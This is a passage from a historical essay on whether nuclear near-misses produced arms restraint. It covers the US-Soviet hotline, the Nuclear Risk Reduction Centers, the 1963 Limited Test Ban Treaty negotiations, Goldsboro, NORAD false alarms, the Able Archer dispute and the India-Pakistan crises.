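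According to the official history, the two governments used the link again during the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973. The history gives no details of what they wrote, so it does not show whether the hotline shortened the confrontation that led to the American nuclear alert. Jimmy Carter later said he had used the hotline to send the harshest message of his presidency, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979.

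### Satellites and the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

The first link was vulnerable to accidental breaks because its cables crossed several countries. In September 1971 the two governments agreed to add two satellite circuits, which began working in 1978. They kept the original circuits running until then, as the annex to their agreement required. They added fax machines in the 1980s and email in 2008.

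A second agreement signed in 1971 dealt with accidents. It partly filled a gap in the 1963 memorandum by specifying some occasions for using the hotline, such as an unexplained incident involving a nuclear weapon or a missile launch that the other side might misread.

The next major addition had more to do with the tensions of the early 1980s than with Cuba. In 1983, a working group led by Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed that each country set up a centre to watch around the clock for events that might lead to a nuclear incident. The group wanted the two staffs to discuss nuclear doctrine and stay in close contact during a crisis, for instance if terrorists obtained a nuclear weapon. Several alarming incidents that autumn strengthened its case, and President Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in 1985 to begin expert talks.

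The agreement of 15 September 1987, which set up the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, was narrower. The centres, one in the State Department and the other in the Soviet Ministry of Defence, mostly exchanged the notices that arms control treaties required. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) cites CIA reports that the Soviet delegation had insisted on limiting the centres to nuclear matters. Some American commentators instead blamed the Reagan administration, suspecting that it wanted to keep Congress out of the negotiations.

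Exchanging routine messages gave the centres' staff constant practice. The American centre exchanged 1,800 messages with its Soviet counterpart in its first year, and the two countries later sent more than 25,000 notices under New START alone. Leaders rarely used the hotline, but officials at the centres dealt with each other every day without needing a president's approval for each message.

That routine proved useful in an emergency on 11 September 2001. The United States had raised its alert level to DEFCON 3 after the terrorist attacks, and the military's own link to Moscow, in the damaged Pentagon, was not working. Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage used the centre to tell Russia about the alert and added, "This is not directed at Russia". Gottemoeller and Zhukov contrast this with January 1995, when Norway told the Russian Foreign Ministry about a research rocket but the notice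 never reached the Ministry of Defence, and Russian forces went on alert. They assume a notice sent through the Russian centre would have prevented the scare, which is plausible because the centre belongs to the Ministry of Defence.

The centres kept working after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. That year the United States sent 1,182 New START notices and received 891. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, but both governments continued to notify each other of ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. Russian leaders still made nuclear threats, which the channel was not designed to prevent.

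### What sort of restraint this was

On the day of the signing, the White House called the hotline "a limited but practical step forward in arms control and disarmament", though the agreement did not limit either side's weapons. The main expense, which the two governments shared, was renting telegraph lines. They did not need inspectors, because neither could gain much by cheating.

The hotline shows only that both governments wanted to survive a crisis and thought better communication would help. This is weak evidence that fear changed their behaviour, because even a government determined to win the arms race would want to avoid an accidental war. A frightened government accepting a real military disadvantage would be much stronger evidence.

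The hotline could help leaders show restraint in a crisis, but only if they chose to use it that way, and sometimes they did not use it at all. Neither side sent a message in the tense weeks before the 1967 war. Eszter Simon and Agnes Simon, whose study of that war Miller cites, take this as a sign that Moscow was not trying to prevent the war. Taylor and Bean note that when Soviet computers wrongly reported an American missile attack in September 1983, the Soviet military did not use the hotline to ask whether the attack was real. That is understandable, because a government that believed it was under attack would have little reason to trust a denial.

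Speed can also do harm. In 1967 the two leaders were writing to each other so quickly that they did not take account of an important meeting between their diplomats. In 1991 the strategic analyst Desmond Ball concluded that the hotline would not survive a nuclear exchange, so leaders could not rely on it to help end one.

Clingendael's *The Origins, Use and Development of Hot Line Diplomacy* (2006) argues that governments have increasingly valued hotlines for prestige rather than for use in crises. Britain tried to join the original link, and by 2020 there were more than a dozen others. A new hotline may therefore be a sign that two governments want to look responsible or important, not that they have become more cautious.

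Despite these objections, the 1963 link was not a mistake. It was cheap, and Johnson's messages about the fleet alone probably justified the cost. But Schelling had hoped it would be the first of many preparations for calming a crisis, and in 1984 he wrote that it "certainly did not initiate a proliferation" of them. The leaders quickly fixed the communication problem that had frustrated them in October 1962, then took few similar measures for years.

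## How far the crisis caused the 1963 test ban

Unlike the hotline, the test ban limited what the superpowers could do with their weapons, but its link to the missile crisis is weaker. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union had been negotiating about nuclear tests since 1958. Most of the treaty they signed in August 1963 came from a draft that Britain and the United States had offered a year earlier, two months before the crisis. By then, people in many countries had spent years campaigning against radioactive fallout from the tests.

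### Castle Bravo and the testing moratorium

American scientists expected the Castle Bravo bomb to yield about 8 megatons when they exploded it in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. It yielded 15, roughly a thousand times as much as the Hiroshima bomb. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, cite a military analysis from that May, which found that such an explosion could make about 5,000 square miles dangerous to people. Fallout from the test contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. One of them died, and radiation certainly played a part.

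The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American tests, denied that fallout harmed health, but its own studies were less reassuring, particularly about strontium-90, a radioactive material that was getting into food. In 2001 an American government study tentatively concluded that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths.

The three nuclear powers carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958. Eisenhower complained in 1954 that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". The Soviet Union proposed a test ban in May 1955, but Kimball and Boese note in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40* that the plan also required closing all foreign military bases, which the United States was never going to accept.

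On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did. Eisenhower came under pressure to respond, and his scientific advisers told him a ban was in the national interest because it would help the United States keep its lead in most kinds of nuclear weapon. In August he offered to stop testing for a year. All three governments hurried through a last round of tests that autumn, and negotiations opened in Geneva on 31 October.

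The moratorium lasted nearly three years. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) attributes the trouble in the talks partly to doubts about verification, domestic pressure to resume testing and each side's wish to win over world opinion. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during the Berlin crisis. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks later and atmospheric tests the following April. The nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests in 1962. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the American series in the Pacific ran until 3 November, so the United States was still testing in the atmosphere throughout the missile crisis.

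### Explosions and earthquakes

A nuclear explosion in the open air is easy to detect from far away. Aircraft can collect its radioactive debris, and instruments on the ground can pick up its sound waves and electromagnetic pulse. A deep underground explosion leaves most of its debris in the rock, so a distant observer must rely on seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. An explosion first pushes the ground outward in every direction, while an earthquake pushes it outward in some directions and inward in others. Seismologists can use this difference to tell the two apart when the signal is strong, but background noise hides the first movement of a weak signal.

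In the summer of 1958, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva and agreed on a monitoring system of 170 control posts. They thought it could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. They did not settle who would staff the posts or who would decide when a suspicious tremor justified sending inspectors.

The Americans soon lost confidence in this system. After a series of underground tests that autumn, Air Force analysts reported that far more Soviet earthquakes resembled small explosions than the experts had assumed. The analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes, but their work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years. Albert Latter, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, also calculated that a government could muffle a test by setting off the bomb in a huge cavern. In theory,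 a 100-kiloton explosion could look like one of half a kiloton. Hiding even ten kilotons would have required a hole of about a million cubic metres, which a US government adviser thought almost impossible to dig. But in July 1959 Eisenhower heard that inspectors would have to check about 1,715 tremors a year to be reasonably sure of catching small tests, and he concluded that controlling underground testing looked impossible.

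The American solution was to inspect a sample. In 1960 officials settled on 20 per cent of the unidentified events above a certain size, or about 20 inspections a year. They expected this to make cheating too risky, though not to catch every violation.

A rough calculation shows why the two sides argued about the number of inspections. Suppose there are 100 unidentified events a year, ten of them secret tests, and that inspectors choose at random and a visit always exposes a test. Twenty inspections would then have about a 90 per cent chance of catching at least one test, seven would have a 53 per cent chance, and three a 27 per cent chance. These assumptions are favourable to the inspectors, since one American scientific adviser thought a visit had very little chance of finding proof. But by 1962 American researchers in the Vela programme had found that there were fewer earthquakes that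 could be mistaken for tests than the government had believed, so the United States could accept fewer inspections.

The Soviet government maintained that each country's own instruments were good enough to monitor a ban, according to *Comprehensive Test Ban*, a history by the American arms control agency. Khrushchev thought inspection was a cover for espionage. His suspicion had some basis, because Eisenhower had said he wanted "qualified observers" inside the Soviet Union, and American officials hoped that inspection would open up Soviet society. Khrushchev also wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". In 1960 his government offered to allow three inspections a year, but it withdrew the offer in November 1961.

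### The limited ban on offer before October 1962

Negotiators could avoid this problem by leaving underground tests out of the ban. Eisenhower proposed a ban on atmospheric tests in April 1959, and Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed another in September 1961. Khrushchev rejected both and demanded a complete ban. That November his government proposed a treaty covering the atmosphere, outer space and under water, but it also wanted a halt to underground tests without inspections, so the West refused.

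The Western offers were partly for show. Early in 1962 Carl Kaysen, one of Kennedy's national security aides, recommended another in a *Memorandum From the President's Deputy Special Assistant for National Security Affairs*. Kaysen expected the Soviets to refuse, which would put the United States "in a better public position" when it began its own tests that spring. He added that this alone did not justify making the offer.

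On 27 August 1962 the United States and Britain gave the Geneva disarmament conference two draft treaties. One banned all tests and required inspections, while the other banned only tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, without inspections. The Soviet Union quickly rejected both. If fear of war had been enough to produce the test ban, Khrushchev could have accepted the second draft in November.

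### Two inspections or eight

Both leaders returned to seeking a complete ban. In his letter of 19 December 1962, Khrushchev accepted two or three inspections a year and three automatic seismic stations, known as "black boxes", on Soviet territory. He had already offered three inspections in 1960, so he was returning to an old position, although the offer looked like an early result of the crisis.

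Khrushchev also thought he was accepting an American offer. On 30 October, two days after the crisis ended, the American negotiator Arthur Dean talked with Vasily Kuznetsov, and the Soviets came away believing that Washington would settle for two to four inspections. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten, and his aide supported him. Kennedy (1963), in his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that eight to ten was already a large concession from the 12 to 20 the United States had previously wanted. He added that the places Khrushchev had suggested for the black boxes were outside the main earthquake zones and would not help much in identifying earthquakes in those zones.

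The misunderstanding made Khrushchev less willing to bargain. Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor who acted as a go-between, told Secretary of State Dean Rusk that, according to a Soviet official, the leadership felt "hoodwinked" and Khrushchev needed results to show for his attempts to reach agreement with the West. Rusk recorded this account in a *Memorandum of Conversation*.

In January 1963 Kennedy privately authorised his negotiators to accept as few as five inspections a year, but the Soviets would not discuss any number above three. The United States reduced its official demand to seven in February, according to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*. In March Khrushchev told the British ambassador that he would not add a single inspection. That spring Kennedy and Macmillan argued in a joint letter that the gap between three and seven "should not be impossible to resolve" (*Telegram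 From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union*). *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a contemporary newspaper report in Papers Past, described an offer to spread about 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year.

By then the gap over the number of inspections was small, but Burr and Montford doubt that closing it would have been enough to produce a treaty. The two sides had not agreed on what the inspectors could do. Kennedy also needed two-thirds of the Senate, where conservatives in both parties already thought his terms too weak. In April the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that the United States had to go on testing "in all environments" to keep its superiority.

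### From American University to Moscow

In April, in a private *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, Kennedy blamed the dispute over numbers on "an honest misunderstanding" and suggested sending a senior representative to Moscow for informal talks. He and Macmillan also proposed sending envoys to discuss the test ban itself, and Khrushchev agreed.

Kennedy announced the Moscow talks in his speech at American University on 10 June 1963. He still hoped for a complete ban, but he also promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Allison considers this promise an important step towards mutual restraint. The United States gave up fairly little by making it, since it had finished its Pacific tests seven months earlier. Khrushchev still called the speech the best by any president since Roosevelt, and the JFK Library notes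 that he allowed the Soviet press to reprint it.

On 2 July, in East Berlin, Khrushchev finally accepted a ban that left out underground tests. He also repeated his proposal for a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact. When the American envoy, Averell Harriman, and his British colleague, Lord Hailsham, met him in Moscow on 15 July, he withdrew even the two or three inspections he had offered. He said Western promises not to spy reminded him of a cat promising to eat only the mice and leave the bacon alone. Harriman and Hailsham recorded that their governments would have preferred a complete ban, and moved on to the limited one.

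The negotiators needed only ten days because they were working from the draft of August 1962. The Americans gave up a clause allowing peaceful nuclear explosions in the three environments, and in return the Soviets accepted a clause on withdrawal. Harriman wanted this clause to mention other countries' nuclear explosions, which to the Americans meant a Chinese test. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, objected, and they settled on the phrase "extraordinary events" related to the subject of the treaty. Gromyko repeatedly brought up the non-aggression pact but eventually agreed to a test ban without one.

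After the three governments signed the treaty on 5 August, Kennedy had to win over the Senate. The Joint Chiefs supported him on four conditions: an aggressive programme of underground tests, well-funded weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests and better monitoring of other countries. Maintaining that readiness until 1993 cost between $1.6 billion and $3 billion. Senator William Fulbright assured his colleagues that the treaty would not restrict the use of nuclear weapons in wartime. The Senate approved it on 24 September by 80 votes to 19.

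### Testing moves underground

The treaty ended atmospheric testing by its three original parties, but France and China refused to sign. France carried out 50 atmospheric tests in the South Pacific up to 1974, and China exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and tested 22 more in the atmosphere up to 1980. Even so, far less new fallout entered the atmosphere than in the years before the treaty.

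The treaty did much less to slow weapons development. By the usual count, the United States carried out 1,030 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 715. About three-quarters of these tests were underground, and most of the underground tests took place after 1963. Burr and Montford argue that the treaty helped the superpowers develop weapons because it made underground testing routine. Kimball and Boese add that it weakened the campaign for a complete ban by removing the part of the arms race that people could see and found most offensive.

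### What made Khrushchev change his mind

The Western governments had been offering a limited ban since before the crisis, so the main question is why Khrushchev accepted one in July 1963. The crisis may have made him readier to deal with Kennedy. Their letters to each other in October and December 1962 linked their escape from war to a test ban. But Khrushchev continued to reject a limited ban until late spring 1963, half a year after the danger had passed.

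Khrushchev's quarrel with China fits the timing better. Mao Zedong's government wanted its own bomb and regarded the Moscow talks as an attempt to stop it from getting one. A July 1963 report preserved by Papers Past quotes the official Chinese news agency accusing Washington of exploiting the differences between China and the Soviet Union for this purpose. The future Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping was in Moscow that month for bitter talks with the Soviet party. A treaty with the Americans would have been awkward while Khrushchev still hoped to repair relations with Beijing, but it became a way to isolate China once those relations were beyond repair. Harriman believed Khrushchev wanted this, and Gromyko's wife told the American ambassador much the same thing at a reception.

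Wang (2020) argues that Washington pursued the test ban treaty mainly to use the Sino-Soviet split against the Chinese nuclear programme. The National Security Archive's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) describes some officials' interest in arranging with Moscow to bomb Chinese nuclear sites and present it as an accident. Harriman had instructions to find out whether Khrushchev would join the United States in acting against the programme. Khrushchev would not admit to being worried about it, and told Harriman that the Chinese would become "more restrained" once they had nuclear weapons. American analysts suspected that he was less calm than he pretended.

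Explaining the test ban by the Sino-Soviet split does not entirely rule out the missile crisis as a cause. China's leaders had publicly attacked Khrushchev for giving in over Cuba, which made the split worse. The crisis may therefore have helped bring about the ban indirectly, by damaging his relations with an ally, as well as by frightening him. The indirect effect does not support the idea that leaders learn restraint from fear.

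A wider hope of stopping the spread of nuclear weapons mattered more to Kennedy. In March 1963 he said he feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. But his experts doubted that a test ban would do much by itself. In February the arms control agency called it a useful step towards other measures, and Robert McNamara considered even a complete ban necessary but not sufficient. A limited ban would do even less, because a determined country could develop a bomb through underground tests. Some of Kennedy's advisers nevertheless thought it "worth a try".

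Khrushchev also had economic reasons. He opened the Moscow meeting by complaining that military spending used up resources and so shortened people's lives, according to *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*. In an analysis two weeks later, the CIA listed several Soviet motives, including putting pressure on China, stopping the spread of nuclear weapons and calming Europe so that Moscow could cut its defence budget.

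In his television address on the treaty, Kennedy called it partly the product of Western "patience and vigilance" and mentioned the West's firmness in Berlin and Cuba. He later told the Senate that the growth of the American arsenal had helped persuade others to accept limits. He was trying to win over sceptics who feared the treaty would weaken the United States, so these remarks are poor evidence of why Khrushchev agreed.

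### Germany and Berlin

In *A Constructed Peace* (1999), Trachtenberg explains the treaty as part of a European settlement. He argues that both superpowers could accept the division of Europe, and that the most dangerous open question was whether West Germany would get nuclear weapons. In the settlement that took shape by 1963, West Germany would remain without them, American troops would stay there, and the Soviet Union would leave West Berlin alone. The test ban helped because West Germany could hardly build a nuclear force without testing, and its allies wanted it to sign.

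The Soviet Union feared a West German bomb. *The Long Shadow of the Past* (2024) recounts that Chancellor Konrad Adenauer renounced developing nuclear weapons inside the Federal Republic in 1954. His promise did not rule out a share in another country's weapons. By 1963 Washington was proposing the Multilateral Force, a fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several NATO countries. Kennedy saw it as a way to satisfy West Germany without giving it a bomb, but Moscow considered it a step towards one. Kennedy gave Harriman considerable freedom to use the force as a bargaining chip in the Moscow talks.

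Adenauer's reaction also suggests that Germany was an important part of the negotiations. He was bitter that Washington had not consulted him. According to *Cold War*, a TIME report from that summer, his government feared that the treaty and a non-aggression agreement would together raise the status of East Germany, which the West did not recognise. McNamara had to assure him that letting the East Germans sign did not imply recognition.

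However, the Moscow talks settled very little about Germany. The treaty does not mention it, the West avoided the non-aggression pact, and Khrushchev showed little interest in Harriman's questions about stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. According to CNA, the two governments worked out their differences over the Multilateral Force only between 1964 and 1966. In late 1962 a Soviet official was still telling Cousins that Western forces in West Berlin should fly a United Nations flag. Trachtenberg's argument better explains why both superpowers could accept the treaty than why they concluded it in the summer of 1963.

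It also means the missile crisis explains less of the settlement. If Khrushchev had become content with the Berlin Wall by January 1962, as Craig and Radchenko believe, part of the settlement was in place before he sent missiles to Cuba. The crisis may still have mattered, because it left him with little hope of getting more through threats.

### What would have happened without the crisis

A limited ban was likely in the 1960s even without the crisis. The West had a draft treaty ready, both superpowers had just completed large series of atmospheric tests, and the Americans knew how to continue testing underground. People would have kept protesting about fallout, and relations between the Soviet Union and China were already deteriorating.

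The crisis probably brought the treaty forward by changing how the two leaders dealt with each other. In December 1961 Macmillan had urged Kennedy to appeal to Khrushchev for a test ban, and Kennedy worried that this would limit his freedom to develop weapons. By April 1963 Kennedy was offering to send Khrushchev a personal envoy. It is hard to imagine Kennedy giving the American University speech, or Khrushchev receiving it so warmly, without the crisis. Nobody can say how many years earlier the treaty came as a result, but a Chinese test in 1964 with no treaty in place might have made an agreement much harder, since the Joint Chiefs would have had a new reason to keep testing.

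The crisis did not change either side's main demand in the dispute over a complete ban. Khrushchev still would not let more than a few foreigners inspect his country, and Kennedy still could not persuade the Senate to accept a treaty without enough inspections. Fear had encouraged both governments to try again, but it had not made them trust each other. They spent most of the nine months after the crisis on the inspection problem, partly because they disagreed about what Dean had told Kuznetsov, and then gave up on it.

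### A harm already being suffered

Fallout best explains why the treaty took the form it did. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater, and allowed underground tests only if their radioactive debris stayed inside the testing country's borders. Both leaders paid attention to public concern about fallout. Kennedy worried more than his advisers about radiation in milk, and asked whether anyone would be able to photograph a mushroom cloud over Nevada. Khrushchev told Harriman that a ban in the three environments would satisfy world opinion. But the same concern had not stopped either government from resuming tests in 1961 and 1962. Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty* therefore overstates its effect in claiming that it finally forced them to negotiate.

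The test ban is therefore a poor example of a near-miss producing arms restraint by itself. Castle Bravo was an actual disaster, and every large atmospheric test after it added to a harm that people were already suffering. The American and Soviet leaders who had been through the missile crisis stopped the tests that spread fallout but continued those that mainly served the arms race.

The tests that did the most harm were also the easiest to detect, so public suffering does not explain the whole difference. Debris that drifted across borders contaminated milk, but it also gave other governments proof of a test without inspectors. Underground explosions caused much less contamination and provided much less proof, so campaigners had less to protest about and a ban was much harder to negotiate.

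## Other near-misses and disasters compared

Fear in October 1962 may have helped produce the hotline and the test ban, but most other nuclear scares had no similar effect. Some led to better equipment or procedures, and one or two may have changed a leader's policy. None of the best-known cases led to an agreement between nuclear rivals as quickly as the missile crisis led to the hotline.

| What happened | Who knew at the time | Did leaders feel fear? | What changed |
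| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 1961: an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs | The Air Force, weapons scientists and senior officials | Not while it was happening, though it worried Robert McNamara afterwards | Engineers slowly made the bombs safer |
| November 1979 and June 1980: American computers reported Soviet missile attacks that were not happening | Duty officers, commanders and, in one case, the national security adviser | President Carter learned of the alarms afterwards; Leonid Brezhnev complained of "extreme anxiety" | Tighter safeguards and plans for a separate test site |
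| September 1983: a Soviet satellite system reported American missiles | Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, and the General Staff | No sign of it | No known change in policy |
| November 1983: Soviet air units went on alert during Able Archer, a NATO nuclear exercise | Military and intelligence officers on both sides | Historians disagree about Moscow; President Reagan came to think the Soviets were afraid | Possibly Reagan's approach to Moscow |
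| January 1995: Russian radar operators took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile | Russian commanders and President Yeltsin | Unclear | In 2000 Russia and the United States agreed on a joint warning centre, which never opened |
| May to July 1999: India and Pakistan fought near Kargil, in Kashmir | Both governments and the public | American leaders did; the evidence for Indian and Pakistani leaders is thin | Pakistan withdrew, but a worse crisis began two years later |
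| December 2001 to October 2002: the Indian and Pakistani armies mobilised against each other | Both governments and the public | Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, probably did in May 2002 | A ceasefire in Kashmir in 2003 and secret talks |

Only the crisis of 2001–02 closely resembles October 1962, because the danger lasted for weeks and at least one of the leaders seems to have feared war at the time. In most of the other cases, either policymakers learned of the danger only after it had passed, or the people who were frightened could not set policy.

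### Accidents and false alarms

The Goldsboro crash happened four days after Kennedy took office and killed three of the bomber's crew. According to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), the aircraft's break-up pulled out safety pins and started the arming sequence in both bombs. One landed almost intact, and only a switch still set to "safe" kept it from exploding. The other fell without a working parachute. The impact turned its switch to "armed" but also broke the contacts it needed to detonate.

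A government weapons expert, whose review appears in *Final Switch Goldsboro 1961* (2013), wrote that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe. McNamara said a few years later that the country had escaped through "literally the failure of two wires to cross".

Even so, bombers kept flying with hydrogen bombs for another seven years. Two later crashes, at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and Thule in Greenland in 1968, contaminated land with plutonium, and the United States had to clean up its allies' territory. It ended the routine flights after the second crash. Long-range missiles had made the flights less necessary by then, so the contamination was probably not the only reason.

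In the mid-1970s, experts at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, warned that some bombs might still be unsafe in an accident. Senior officials decided it was acceptable to "do more studies" and improve the stockpile gradually, because no weapon had ever exploded by accident. In effect, they counted Goldsboro as evidence of safety. Sandia's experts found this disturbing and singled out four types of weapon for urgent attention. The Defense Department accepted their recommendations in principle in 1979.

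In November 1979, software that simulated a Soviet attack somehow got onto the live screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command. The screens showed 1,400 missiles, and eight minutes later NORAD concluded that an attack was under way, according to documents from the National Security Archive. Ten fighters took off, as did the airborne command post from which the President would have directed a nuclear war, though he was not on board. In June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip put stray 2s into messages that should have reported no missiles, and bomber crews started their engines.

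During one of these alarms, the military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, phoned him at three in the morning to say that 250 Soviet missiles were coming, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was about to call Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected nothing. He had not woken his wife, because he thought everyone would be dead in half an hour. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) dates this to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to June 1980. June seems more likely, because the November alarm came shortly before nine in the morning, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*.

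The November alarm had clearly felt like a near-miss to Brzezinski, but it did not make the administration more conciliatory. When Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger", Washington called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable". A State Department adviser thought the reply gratuitously insulting. In December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and relations got much worse.

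A memo in Brzezinski's files, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1977–1980, Volume IV, National Security Policy*, argued against studying the alarms because that might start "debates we cannot win" about weaknesses in the command system. The Senate Armed Services Committee (1980) did investigate them. NORAD tightened its safeguards and planned to test software away from its headquarters. Secretary of Defense Harold Brown told Carter to expect more false alerts, but assured him that the people reading the data would prevent anything irreversible. Scott Sagan objects that officials blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape when they should have examined the whole system's design.

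The Soviet alarm of September 1983 went no further than the General Staff. Petrov decided that the warning was false, and his superiors accepted his judgement at once. The alarm over the Norwegian rocket in 1995 reached President Boris Yeltsin. Russian officers activated the case he would have used to authorise a launch, and he said publicly the next day that he had used it for the first time. But relations with Washington were good, so he had little reason to expect an attack.

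### Able Archer and the dispute over Moscow's fear

Able Archer was an annual exercise in which NATO headquarters practised moving from conventional war to the use of nuclear weapons. In 1983 it ran from 7 to 11 November, when tensions were high. A Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people on board in September, and NATO was about to deploy new American missiles in Western Europe. In the popular account, Soviet leaders thought the exercise was cover for a real attack and prepared to strike first.

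That account began with Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. He remembered a telegram from Moscow on 8 or 9 November reporting an alert at American bases. Nobody has found the telegram in an archive.

*The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) uses East German, Czechoslovak and Soviet records to argue that no one in the Soviet leadership was afraid. The Politburo, the ruling committee, held an emergency meeting after the airliner incident but none about Able Archer. At its next two meetings it mostly discussed domestic matters. East German officers knew the outline of the exercise in advance, and their spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. The Soviet side also lifted its alert on 9 November, the day the exercise moved on to nuclear weapons, which would have been odd if anyone had expected a real attack.

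Miles found that in 1983 the KGB and its allies were still arguing about which signs to count for RYaN, the KGB project that earlier writers thought had raised the alarm. RYaN was supposed to detect preparations for a nuclear attack from signs such as unusually full car parks at the White House, museums moving their artefacts and farmers slaughtering large numbers of livestock. The KGB and its allies did not agree on a final list of 292 signs until 1986.

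The evidence on the other side comes mainly from American intelligence. In *End of Tour Report Addendum*, Perroots (1989) described the exercise from his position as head of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe. The National Security Archive quotes his report that a Soviet air army had gone on alert with "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". Perroots had advised against raising the American alert, and later wondered what would have happened if he had advised raising it. The CIA's *Comments on Memorandum of Lieutenant General Perroots* accepted that the Soviet alert had been "abnormally high". In 1990 a presidential advisory board had "little doubt" that the Soviets had been genuinely worried.

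These findings mostly concern different people, so they contradict each other less than they seem to. Air commanders in East Germany and Poland could have been alarmed, or just careful, while the Politburo discussed the economy. Miles accepts that some units raised their readiness but sees this as normal during a large NATO exercise. His evidence about the leadership is stronger than the opposing evidence, although most KGB files are still closed. He kept to his view in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (2021), which appeared a month after the State Department published Perroots's memorandum.

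Reagan came to believe that the Soviets were afraid. On 18 November he wrote in his diary that they were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to tell them the United States had no such intention. He and his Secretary of State, George Shultz, were already discussing a private channel to Moscow. The following June, in another entry published by the National Security Archive, he wrote that "maybe they are scared of us & think we are a threat", and that he wanted to discuss it face to face. Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, concludes that belief in a war scare, whether or not the scare was real, was part of the reason Reagan sought a steadier relationship with Moscow.

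That conclusion is reasonable, but the exercise was probably a minor cause. The diary entries do not mention it. According to the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1981–1988, Volume IV*, Reagan had adopted a four-part policy towards Moscow in January 1983, which included arms control. His officials kept pursuing it through that year's crises, and the State Department traces the arms talks that opened in March 1985 to that effort.

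Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, gave conflicting accounts. In 1988 he recalled that Reagan had thought that the Soviets were either paranoid or pretending and that the United States should ignore them in both cases. In 2009 he said that the Soviet reaction to Able Archer had been on the President's mind that November.

The television film *The Day After*, which shows a nuclear attack on a town in Kansas, may have affected Reagan as much as any intelligence report. He watched it in October 1983 and wrote that it left him "greatly depressed".

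Even if Able Archer affected Reagan, it does not fit Michael Cohen's model, in which a leader expects destruction within hours or days. Reagan never expected that, but he seems to have realised that his opponent might be frightened, which gave him a different reason for restraint.

### Pakistan after 2002

Pakistan is Cohen's best example outside the Cold War. It had nuclear weapons from about 1990, by his dating, and over the next decade supported a growing insurgency in Indian-controlled Kashmir. His figures for annual deaths there rise from 30 in 1988 to more than 4,500 in 2001.

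In 1999 Pakistani troops occupied heights near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. Himal Southasian's *The South Asian Bomb* puts the dead at 1,300 to 1,750 and counts at least a dozen nuclear threats by senior officials from both countries. Pakistan withdrew under American pressure. Musharraf, then the army chief, did not talk afterwards as if the war had frightened him.

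Musharraf did after the next crisis, which began when gunmen attacked the Indian parliament in December 2001. The Indian and Pakistani armies then faced each other for ten months. In May 2002 militants killed about 30 people at a military camp in Jammu, and India threatened to invade. Musharraf responded with three missile tests and threats of nuclear attack. The Carnegie Endowment (2002) called nuclear war in South Asia "a real prospect". Cohen cites an account in which Musharraf "hardly slept" and feared that nuclear war was imminent.

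In June 2003 Musharraf told the Washington Post that there would be no war because Indian and Pakistani leaders knew its hazards. A ceasefire in Kashmir followed that November, and secret talks may have come close to a settlement. Deaths in Kashmir fell steadily and by 2012 were nearly back to their 1980s level. Cohen attributes the change to Musharraf's fear.

The obvious alternative explanation is American pressure after the attacks of September 2001. Cohen admits that the two influences are hard to separate, but he argues that pressure cannot have been decisive, because Pakistan handed no militants over to India and later released many of those it had arrested. The same evidence also weakens his own case, since a leader terrified of another crisis should have wanted the militants locked up.

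Violence also declined for other reasons. India finished a fence along the dividing line in 2004. Militants tried to kill Musharraf twice in December 2003, which gave him a personal reason to act against them. In an earlier article, Cohen wrote only that Musharraf "may have adopted" a more moderate policy because of fear.

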